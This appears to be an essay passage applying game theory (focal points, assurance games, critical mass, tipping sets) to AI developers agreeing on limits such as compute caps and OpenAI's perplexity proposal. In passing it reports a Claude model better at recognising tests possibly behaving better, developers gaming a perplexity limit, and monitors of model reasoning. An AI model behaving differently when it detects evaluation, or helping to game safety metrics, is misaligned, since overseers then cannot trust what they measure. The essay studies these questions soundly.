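Cues work better than Crawford's result suggests when the game looks like real bargaining. In a 2013 experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players saw a table with two valuable discs on it, and each claimed one or both without knowing the other's claim. They kept the discs they had claimed if their claims didn't overlap, and otherwise got nothing. In some games each player had one disc close to their own base, while in others the discs' positions favoured no particular division.

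| Value of the two discs | Share of the money earned, with a nearby disc each | Without that cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

The cue still helped when the discs differed slightly in value, but its effect almost disappeared when one was worth ten times as much as the other.

Coordination suffered mainly because the players were in conflict over which agreement to choose, and only partly because the payoffs were unequal. A later experiment used games in which the same player got more under either agreement, so neither player had anything to gain by insisting on one of them. Pairs agreed more often in these games than in games where each player had a different favourite, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4. When players did not know which disc was worth more to whom, they followed the cue less often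 than in comparable games where they knew.

Schelling expected focal points to matter even when people can talk. In a 90-second version of the disc game, players could watch each other's claims and revise their own. They tried first to claim every disc and then to make the division as equal as possible. Position mattered only when several divisions were equally good by those standards, and then it influenced who got the larger share.

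Equality can be ambiguous. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, two people bargained over 100 lottery tickets, but the prize was larger for one of them. They usually split the tickets equally when each knew only their own prize, but when both knew both prizes, they often gave more tickets to the person with the smaller prize so that their expected winnings were equal. Two developers could likewise both want "equal" restraint, but one might mean the same maximum size of training run and the other the same loss of revenue.

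A message from one side can be very effective in getting both players to choose the same equilibrium. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) studied a game in which each player preferred a different equilibrium, worth 600 points to one and 200 to the other. Pairs reached the first player's favourite 19% of the time. That rose to 62% when the first player moved earlier, even though the second could not see the move, and to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message. Schelling made the same point with two parachutists. If one of them says before the plane fails that he would head for the highest hill, the other will go there to meet him, even if he would rather not climb.

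People differ in the cues they respond to. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014) found that Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt towards an equal one.

### Law as a focal point

People can also learn from a law what to expect of each other. Drivers, for example, have a reason to keep to the legal side of the road even where there are no police, because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same. Most theories explain obedience by fear of penalties or respect for legitimate authority. McAdams and Nadler, in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, argue that a law can also affect behavior by making one outcome salient, and they tested this in two experiments that held penalties and legitimacy constant.

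A suggestion can create a focal point even when the person making it has no power to enforce it, as one of Schelling's puzzles shows. A man has lost $16, and the finder wants half of it as a reward. The owner has offered $2. They must each write down a claim without talking, and the house will keep the money if the claims add up to more than $16. A respected mediator with no power over either of them suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 people who answered followed the suggestion.

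The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast apply a similar idea to punishment. Traders can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, but this works only if enough of them refuse, and they may disagree about what counts as cheating. A public legal rule gives them a single answer, so they can act together even if the state doesn't enforce it. Customers, investors and employees could put pressure on an AI developer in the same way.

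The focal effect has limits, however. A law can coordinate people only if they want to coordinate. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that is sure its rival will obey still gains by breaking the law. Even in an assurance game, the law has to change expectations enough. If it raises each developer's confidence that its rival will hold back from 50% to 60%, and the threshold is 2/3, both will keep racing. Two countries may also pass different laws, which would give their developers two possible focal points and conflicting interests over which to follow.

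### Two jobs for a focal point

AI developers need a focal point both to choose restraint over racing and to choose one form of restraint among many, such as a pause, a slower pace or a cap on the size of training runs.

In an assurance game, both developers prefer joint restraint, but each risks holding back alone. Most experiments on focal points provide little evidence about the effect of that risk, because players who failed to match got nothing whichever option they had chosen. They show that a label can lead three-quarters of people to choose X when X is no riskier than Y, but not that it could do the same when choosing X leaves a player worse off if the other player doesn't match.

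Choosing a form of restraint is closer to Crawford's game. Each developer may prefer the limit that burdens it least, and small differences in burden could be enough to prevent agreement. Racing needs no such agreement, because a developer can race without knowing how its rival will race.

Developers also have less reason to hold back if they can't agree on what form restraint should take. In the running example, suppose that holding back is worth 4 if both developers adopt the same limit, but 0 if they adopt different ones, because each then sees the other as cheating. Let h be the probability that the rival holds back at all, and m the probability that it chooses the same limit if it does. Holding back is then worth 4hm and racing is worth 3h + 2(1 − h), so holding back is the better choice only if h is at least 2 / (4m − 1).

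| Chance of choosing the same limit (m) | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back (h) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 75% | 100% |
| Below 75% | Restraint never pays |

With two equally plausible limits, m is only 50%, so both developers would race even if each were certain that the other wanted to hold back. Valuing mismatched restraint at 0 is a harsh assumption. If it were worth 1, holding back could be the better choice with m as low as 67%, but both developers would still race at 50%.

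Shortening the list of options can raise m, but not reliably. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) compared choices from restricted and unrestricted sets of options. Each rule they studied would have produced more coordination in the restricted sets if everyone had used it, but people tended to use different rules for restricted and unrestricted sets. When developers can talk, a more direct method is for one of them to propose a limit first. If the others have no rival proposal, they may accept it for the same reason that Schelling's commanders accepted the river.

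## Shared limits AI developers could converge on

Developers that want to hold back together have to settle on the same limit. A limit is a better candidate if there is no similar one nearby that a rival might pick instead, if others can see whether a developer has crossed it, if it tracks danger, and if it burdens rivals about evenly.

The table gives rough answers for the main candidates. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

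| Candidate | Unique? | Visible? | Tracks danger? | Even burden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on training compute | Partly: the numbers are round, but laws use two of them | Partly: big runs need many chips, but companies keep totals secret | Less every year, as algorithms improve | No: it favours efficient developers |
| Full stop | As a slogan, yes; as a rule, it needs definitions | Partly: small-scale research is easy to hide | Yes, but it also gives up the benefits | No: companies that sell only AI lose most |
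| List of red lines | No: many lists are possible | Depends on the line | Yes, for the dangers listed | Fairly even |
| Human control over nuclear launch | Yes | Hardly: command systems are secret | Only one danger | Yes |
| Perplexity limit | No: no number stands out for every developer | Only with shared test data and access to internal models | Partly: it misses later training | No: it favours developers that rely on later training |
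| Several capability measures together | No: each measure needs its own cut-off | Only with access to internal models | Better than any one measure | Unclear |

### 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

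That number entered policy in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report on models above it. It was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so the order covered no known model at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶ to define frontier models, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, which GPT-4 had probably already passed. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses a "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to assess the model and report serious incidents.

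Legislators chose both numbers to separate the largest models of the time from the rest, and a power of ten was a convenient place to do it. Neither number marks a point where models are known to become dangerous. The laws also don't forbid training above the thresholds, so using the numbers as a cap would be new. Developers looking for a cap would probably still think of these numbers first.

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips. But outsiders who can see a data centre can't easily tell how much of its computing went into one model.

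Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a cap. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall from 10²⁶ operations to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. These aren't round numbers, so developers would have to negotiate each one.

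In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, added that a developer with no limit on its internal pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶.

Reasoning at run time weakens the thresholds further. A reasoning model gets better answers by working through a problem at length before it replies, which uses compute that a cap on training doesn't cover. A cap on single runs also leaves out the compute used in research experiments. 机器之心 lists these experiments among the reasons Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

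Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks it trains more efficiently and so has more models below the old threshold. A cap at 10²⁶ would instead burden less efficient rivals more, since they would have to stop while Anthropic could carry on much as before.

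### "Shut it all down"

Schelling's contrast between "no gas" and "some gas" suggests that a ban is easier to converge on than a numerical limit. Some writers on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, apply this to AI. They argue that everyone understands "shut it all down", whereas a rule that allows development under conditions leaves people to bargain over which models it covers, which tests count and who decides that a model has passed. Each developer can hold out for the terms that suit it, and one exception makes the next harder to refuse.

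The argument works better for the slogan than for an actual ban, which has to specify whether companies may keep running existing models, improve them with further training, or build narrow systems for medicine. In his 2023 essay in *Time*, which made the phrase well known, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a cap on the computing power anyone may use for training, which would fall as algorithms improve. So his version of a full stop also needs a number and a way to revise it.

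A ban is also stable under a narrower range of payoffs than a pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, catastrophe must be much worse for joint restraint to be stable if pausing states never reach superintelligence than if they still reach it safely. Altman wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI does not mean "stopping" by "pacing", as Free Press Journal reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. If that reflects OpenAI's payoffs, it might keep to a shared limit but reject a ban.

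Graduated limits, which allow development to continue in steps, have another advantage: developers can find out cheaply whether their rivals will cooperate. Take the running example (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0) and divide it into ten equal steps, each with a tenth of the payoffs. Suppose a developer either races throughout, or holds back until it sees the other race and then races too. The payoffs over all ten steps are:

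- R = 10 × 0.4 = 4, if both start by holding back.
- T = 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.1, for racing against a developer that starts by holding back.
- P = 10 × 0.2 = 2, if both race.
- S = 0 + 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, for starting by holding back against a developer that races.

The belief threshold falls from 67% to about 10% because a developer that misjudges its rival loses only one step. The lower threshold holds only if each developer sees what the other did before the next step begins, and if no single step can give one of them a decisive lead.

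The LessWrong argument still has some force against graduated limits, since developers need a separate line to hold at each step. Once they have passed the first limit, they may expect to pass the second too, like the negotiator who retreats from 50% to 49%. But a ban that the leading companies consider worse than racing can't be an equilibrium among them, however obvious a stopping point it is. Graduated limits might work if developers can agree on the first one.

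### Red lines

A red line forbids a particular use or behaviour and leaves other development alone. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on a set of prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval, but left the choice to governments. Leaving the choice open made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but gave developers no single line to converge on.

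Some red lines are also matters of degree. A model that explains ordinary microbiology gives a little help with biological weapons, so even "No help with biological weapons" is less absolute than it sounds. And a developer may find out only after training a model that it has a forbidden ability.

Human control over nuclear weapons comes closest to "no gas". In November 2024 Biden and President Xi of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This limit has no numerical threshold, and both sides give up little by accepting it. But compliance is hard to check, and a human who makes the final decision may still depend on an AI system's warnings and advice. The limit also does nothing to slow AI development.

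Human control over military decisions in general is much vaguer. It could mean that a person picks every target, approves a list of them, or can only call off an attack. Two governments could therefore both promise it and each think the other was cheating.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit based on what models can do rather than the resources used to build them. Language models produce text one token at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers give a model text it did not see in training and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities with the sign reversed, and lower is better.

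Suppose a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average, 0.80, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is exp(0.80), or about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

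Pachocki's main reason for using perplexity is that it can give warning before anyone knows what to test for. Ordinary benchmarks test abilities that someone has already thought of, and models soon reach the top score, whereas perplexity keeps falling. He wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

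Developers may not have much time to agree on the first limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. If the trend continued, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's window about two and a half months later and leave it after about four months.

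Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. His window contains an obvious candidate, a log-perplexity of 0.693, which is a perplexity of exactly 2. But that number would be special only on OpenAI's test data, because the same model would score differently on other text.

The idea still spread quickly. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, supported the effort and gave a score for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset. The score was 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*.

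On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They wanted developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", and according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations. Passing the first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

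Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, which is what a player in an assurance game fears. But their essay set no numerical limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay also didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

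### Whose perplexity?

Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across companies. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.89, which looks like the difference between two generations of models. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead removes this problem, but the choice of test data still matters. Suleyman also warned that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

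Microsoft's result suggests that a common dataset is possible, but someone would have to choose it. OpenAI's models may be better than others at predicting OpenAI's code. If a cap were measured on that code, this would put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because its models would reach the limit first. With a dataset that suited Anthropic's models better, the disadvantage would shift to Anthropic.

Pachocki listed two difficulties besides the one Kaplan took up. The first is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. The second is that some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, a small fall in perplexity could mean a large gain in intelligence. A limit of 0.68 might therefore be much stricter, or much looser, than it looks.

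### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praising OpenAI for publishing its scores and releasing Anthropic's in return. Anthropic's scores fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, and 0.225 for an internal model from November 2026. They are far below OpenAI's only because the companies use different data and units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

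Kaplan's first objection starts from the weakness that Pachocki had also acknowledged. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, can make it far more capable without changing that loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

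| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

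The second objection is that developers could game a limit on loss while giving up almost nothing. They could change how training winds down, train with a somewhat different objective, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Each can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To get a worse capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Perplexity may have worked well inside OpenAI partly because nobody there had a reason to inflate it.

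Kaplan also argued that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. If a task rewards the wrong thing, intensive training teaches the model to pursue it. His evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. The misbehaviour score fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

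Four models from one company are weak evidence for that claim. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison varies the size of the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it does not test the most important step in the argument. OpenAI has a reason to worry about pretraining too, because as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

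The gaming objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on which kind of training is more dangerous, and it applies to any developer that wants to go faster than the limit allows.

### A yardstick without a limit

OpenAI made perplexity a focal point just by naming it and publishing its own scores. Within two weeks, Microsoft had reported a score on OpenAI's dataset, and Anthropic had released figures that companies normally keep secret, even though it considers the measure inadequate on its own. But a developer gives up much less by agreeing to discuss a measure than by agreeing to stop at a particular value of it.

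Developers also can't tell which of them a given value would hurt. OpenAI doesn't know how Anthropic's best internal model would score on OpenAI's data, and Anthropic doesn't know how OpenAI's would score on Anthropic's data. In the disc experiments, players were less likely to follow a cue when they didn't know which disc was worth more to whom.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these measures cover more of the danger, but they give developers more to disagree about. Developers have to agree on a cut-off for each measure and decide what happens when only one measure exceeds its cut-off.

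A capability index has no natural place for a cut-off either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A rise from 180 to 185 could be trivial or important. Unless a score coincides with a visible change, such as a model defeating its monitors for the first time, developers have no more reason to stop at 180 than at 181.

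Amodei has proposed a rule that depends less on a score. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Developers all measure days the same way, and a month or 100 days would be easy to converge on. But Amodei left the number open, and developers would still have to agree on which models advance the frontier.

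## Critical mass

Once developers have a limit in mind, enough of them still have to adopt it. If there are only two developers, both must. With six, some may hold back while the rest race, and the outcome depends on how many hold back and which ones.

### Hockey helmets and six developers

In 1969 Teddy Green, a hockey player for the Boston Bruins, suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a stick. Most professional players still went without helmets. One told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) uses the case to introduce choices between two options where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each one. Schelling returned to such choices in his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*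 (1978).

Schelling drew these choices as two curves, one showing the payoff from cooperating and the other the payoff from not cooperating, plotted against the number of other people who cooperate. If everyone gains when more people cooperate but the curve for not cooperating is always higher, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If the curve for cooperating starts lower but rises more steeply and crosses the other, the game is an assurance game with two equilibria, one where everyone cooperates and one where no one does.

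Suppose there are six developers. When k of the other five hold back, a developer's payoff is 2k if it also holds back and k + 2.5 if it races. Each developer that holds back makes the world safer for all the others, including those still racing, but it gives more benefit to the others that hold back because they lose fewer customers to faster rivals.

| Developers holding back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to one that leaves | Payoff to each racer | Payoff to a racer that joins |
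| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 7.5 | – | – |

If three of the six developers hold back, each gets 4, which is more than the 2.5 they would get if all six raced. But each could get 4.5 by leaving the group, and a racer could get 6 instead of 5.5 by joining it. A group of three therefore grows if an outsider moves first and falls apart if a member does. In a group of four, each member gets 6 and would get only 5.5 by leaving, while both outsiders would gain by joining. Four is the critical mass, the smallest group in which every member does better by staying and any outsider does better by joining.

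A developer that must choose without knowing what the others will do should hold back if it expects at least 2.5 of them, on average, to hold back too. Being 50% confident in each is enough, because each developer's restraint does some good by itself. In Van Huyck's effort game, where one careless partner ruined the result, a player with 15 partners needed about 95% confidence in each.

Whether restraint gets harder as the field grows depends on whether the payoff depends on how many actors hold back or how many don't. Schelling compares shipowners who want a lighthouse with whalers who want to limit the catch. The shipowners need only enough contributors to make the lighthouse affordable, however many other ships use its light for free. The whalers gain nothing from limiting their own catch if enough others hunt without limits.

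Shared safety research is like the lighthouse example, and a shared risk of disaster is closer to the whaling example. Suppose the payoffs in the table depend on how many rivals are racing, and two more developers enter the field. A developer still does better by holding back only if no more than two rivals race, so the critical mass rises from four of six developers to six of eight.

### One threshold out of place

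The six developers above are identical, and none will go first, but real developers differ in how much they gain from racing. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, allows for such differences by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, where joining becomes safer as the crowd grows and some people need more safety than others.

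In the table, every developer has a threshold of 3. Suppose instead that the six developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developer with threshold 0 holds back without waiting for anyone. The developer with threshold 1 then holds back too, followed by the one with threshold 2, and so on until all six hold back.

Now suppose the threshold of the second developer rises from 1 to 2. The first developer holds back as before, but no other developer is willing to be second, so the process stops at one. In Granovetter's version, the same small change in a crowd of 100 reduces a riot of 100 people to one person breaking a window.

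In the second group, five of the six developers race, but if any one of those five held back, the other four would follow. Someone looking at the group would probably conclude that all five want to race. Granovetter warns that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what their group does.

The chain reaction needs a developer that will hold back alone. The employee petition "Pacing the Frontier" says that competition prevents any company from doing so, which suggests that no frontier developer has a threshold of 0. But developers could also reach joint restraint without a chain reaction. If all six held back at once, each would see five others doing so, which would meet even the highest threshold.

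### Tipping sets

The people in Granovetter's model differ in how readily they join, but each counts equally in everyone else's decision. Among developers, some companies' restraint matters much more than others'. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) examines this problem in airline security. In 1988 terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb with an airline in Malta that had minimal security. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it, and the bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland.

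An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag from a careless airline. The more likely that is, the less it gains from its own screening. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines, in which losing a plane costs 1,000:

- Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of loading a bomb at their own counters. Screening would remove that risk at a cost of 85.
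- Each also has a 10% chance of receiving a bomb from the other, and a 30% chance of receiving one from airline 3.
- If no bombs came from elsewhere, screening would be worth 100. But an airline escapes both of the other dangers only 63% of the time, so screening is worth 63, and neither airline does it.
- If airline 3 starts screening, the value rises to 90, and airlines 1 and 2 both start too.

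Airline 3 is a tipping set, a group whose cooperation makes cooperating worthwhile for everyone else. It won't start by itself, because screening would cost it 200. But if all three airlines screened, the expected cost would fall from 433 to 85 for each of airlines 1 and 2 and from 352 to 200 for airline 3. Airlines 1 and 2 could therefore profitably pay airline 3 to begin.

In the AI version, a disaster that ruins every developer takes the place of the bomb. If caution costs a developer 85 and removes a 10% chance of losing 1,000, it is worthwhile only if the chance that somebody else causes the disaster is 15% or less. If one reckless rival has a 30% chance of causing it, caution is not worthwhile for any of the others, however careful they are.

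Under some simplifying assumptions, Heal and Kunreuther prove that the smallest tipping set consists of the participants that impose the most risk on the rest, and is also the cheapest group to pay. In their model, tipping is possible only if a second disaster adds less damage than the first, as it would if the first destroyed the whole industry.

Sometimes the harm depends only on the leading developer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the safety threshold. A developer behind the frontier then makes nobody safer by slowing down if the leader does not. Restraint by the leader alone is not enough either, because the second-placed developer will soon overtake it. The tipping set therefore has to include every developer that could take the lead while the limit is in force.

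A first mover can also tip the others by making it easier to follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, give the example of unleaded petrol, which required a new additive, new engines and changes to refineries. The United States went first and developed the additive and the engines. Japanese and European carmakers had to build the new engines anyway to keep selling there, so their own countries had little left to do except adapt refineries. A developer that published a reliable way to monitor its models could similarly make it easier for its rivals to be cautious, whereas one that only paused would not.

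Setting an example doesn't always lead others to follow it. The European Union adopted limits on greenhouse gases and urged other countries to do the same, but not all of them did. As Heal and Kunreuther point out, the EU could therefore be at most one part of a tipping set, a group whose adoption leads everyone else to adopt.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated AI races among 100 to about 1,000 developers to study influence. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and every developer competes with every other. If the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though safe development is better for the group.

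In simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, unsafe development was much less common when a few developers had many competitors and most had few. They suggest that regulators could change the whole group's behaviour by focusing on an influential minority. But a disaster in their model hurts only the developers that took the risk, and the real frontier has only a handful of developers, so the simulations are weak evidence about a shared catastrophe.

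### Tipping points in the laboratory

The best-known figure for a critical mass is 25%. It comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which reports an experiment with 194 people recruited into ten online groups. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each chose a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added a committed minority of confederates, who kept using a different one.

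In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other people were using the new name at the end. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In the other five groups, the minority was 25% to 31% of the group, and 72% to 100% of the others adopted the new name. In one case, adding a single confederate was enough for the minority to succeed where it had otherwise failed.

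A minority can succeed this way because people judge by their own recent experience. Someone who meets several confederates in a row may switch to the new name, which makes other people more likely to encounter it. Centola and colleagues estimated that participants remembered about 12 meetings. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, a person will have encountered it in most of their last 12 meetings about 1.4% of the time. If a fifth uses it, the figure is 0.4%. The tipping point therefore depends on how much people remember, and Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to apply everywhere.

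In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gave people a gradually growing reason to abandon a norm, but penalized them for behaving differently from others. In 96% of their experimental societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants could choose the penalty for not conforming, they set it too high, so harmful norms survived. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

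These results don't transfer easily to a commercial race. In the naming game, the old name becomes less useful as people abandon it, so the last people using it have the strongest reason to switch. But a developer that keeps racing earns more each time a rival slows down. In the six-developer example, its payoff rises from 2.5 when nobody else holds back to 7.5 when everyone else does. Restraint spreads in that example only because the payoff from holding back rises even faster.

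The confederates were also following instructions, and they lost nothing they cared about when they failed to match. A developer that acted as a committed minority would lose customers and staff for as long as the others raced. A quarter of six developers is one or two, well short of the four that the example requires. The 25% figure may be a better guide to habits that require little sacrifice from developers, such as publishing safety tests when they release a model.

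### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is an international treaty that restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer. Manufacturers once used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1987, 23 countries agreed to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. Heal and Kunreuther report that 196 had ratified the treaty by 2010.

Barrett attributes much of this success to trade rules, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The protocol banned trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products that used them. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, until staying out cost more than joining.

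A trade ban also hurts members, who lose their trade with outsiders, so it works only if the group is large enough. Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and each trading partner that a country loses costs it 1. Replacing CFCs costs a country 30 more than it gains from its own cut in emissions. If 50 others have joined, joining costs 30 plus 49 lost partners, or 79 in total, while staying out costs 50. If 80 others have joined, joining costs 49 and staying out costs 80. Payments from richer countries and cheaper substitutes both reduce the 30:

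| Situation | Net cost of replacing CFCs | Others that must join before joining pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trade ban | 30 | Joining never pays |
| Trade ban | 30 | 65 |
| Trade ban and a payment of 20 | 10 | 55 |
| No trade ban, very cheap substitutes | −10 | 0 |

Under its minimum-participation clause, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 ratifications from members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. The first countries to ratify therefore did not risk starting a trade ban in a group too small to benefit from it. The Kigali Amendment, which later extended the protocol to another group of chemicals, has a trade measure that begins only at a set level of participation, as the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* explains.

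Such a clause can also lower the critical mass. Suppose the six developers sign an agreement that lapses if fewer than three take part. If exactly three take part and one leaves, the other two start racing too, so the one that left gets 2.5 instead of the 4 it would get by staying. Without the clause, it would get 4.5 by leaving. The clause therefore makes a group of three stable, and since outsiders gain by joining, the group can grow to six.

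A minimum participation requirement doesn't achieve much if countries have no incentive to join. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, also had such a requirement, but Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the protocol did little to change behaviour. He thinks a climate treaty must attract broad participation, make members comply and require large emissions cuts, all at once.

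Kyoto did none of these. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target. Canada and Japan ratified only after winning generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. A demanding minimum can encourage such bargaining, because it makes each large country's signature more valuable.

Payments helped bring poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol. In 1990, members agreed to set up a fund to cover those countries' costs of replacing CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

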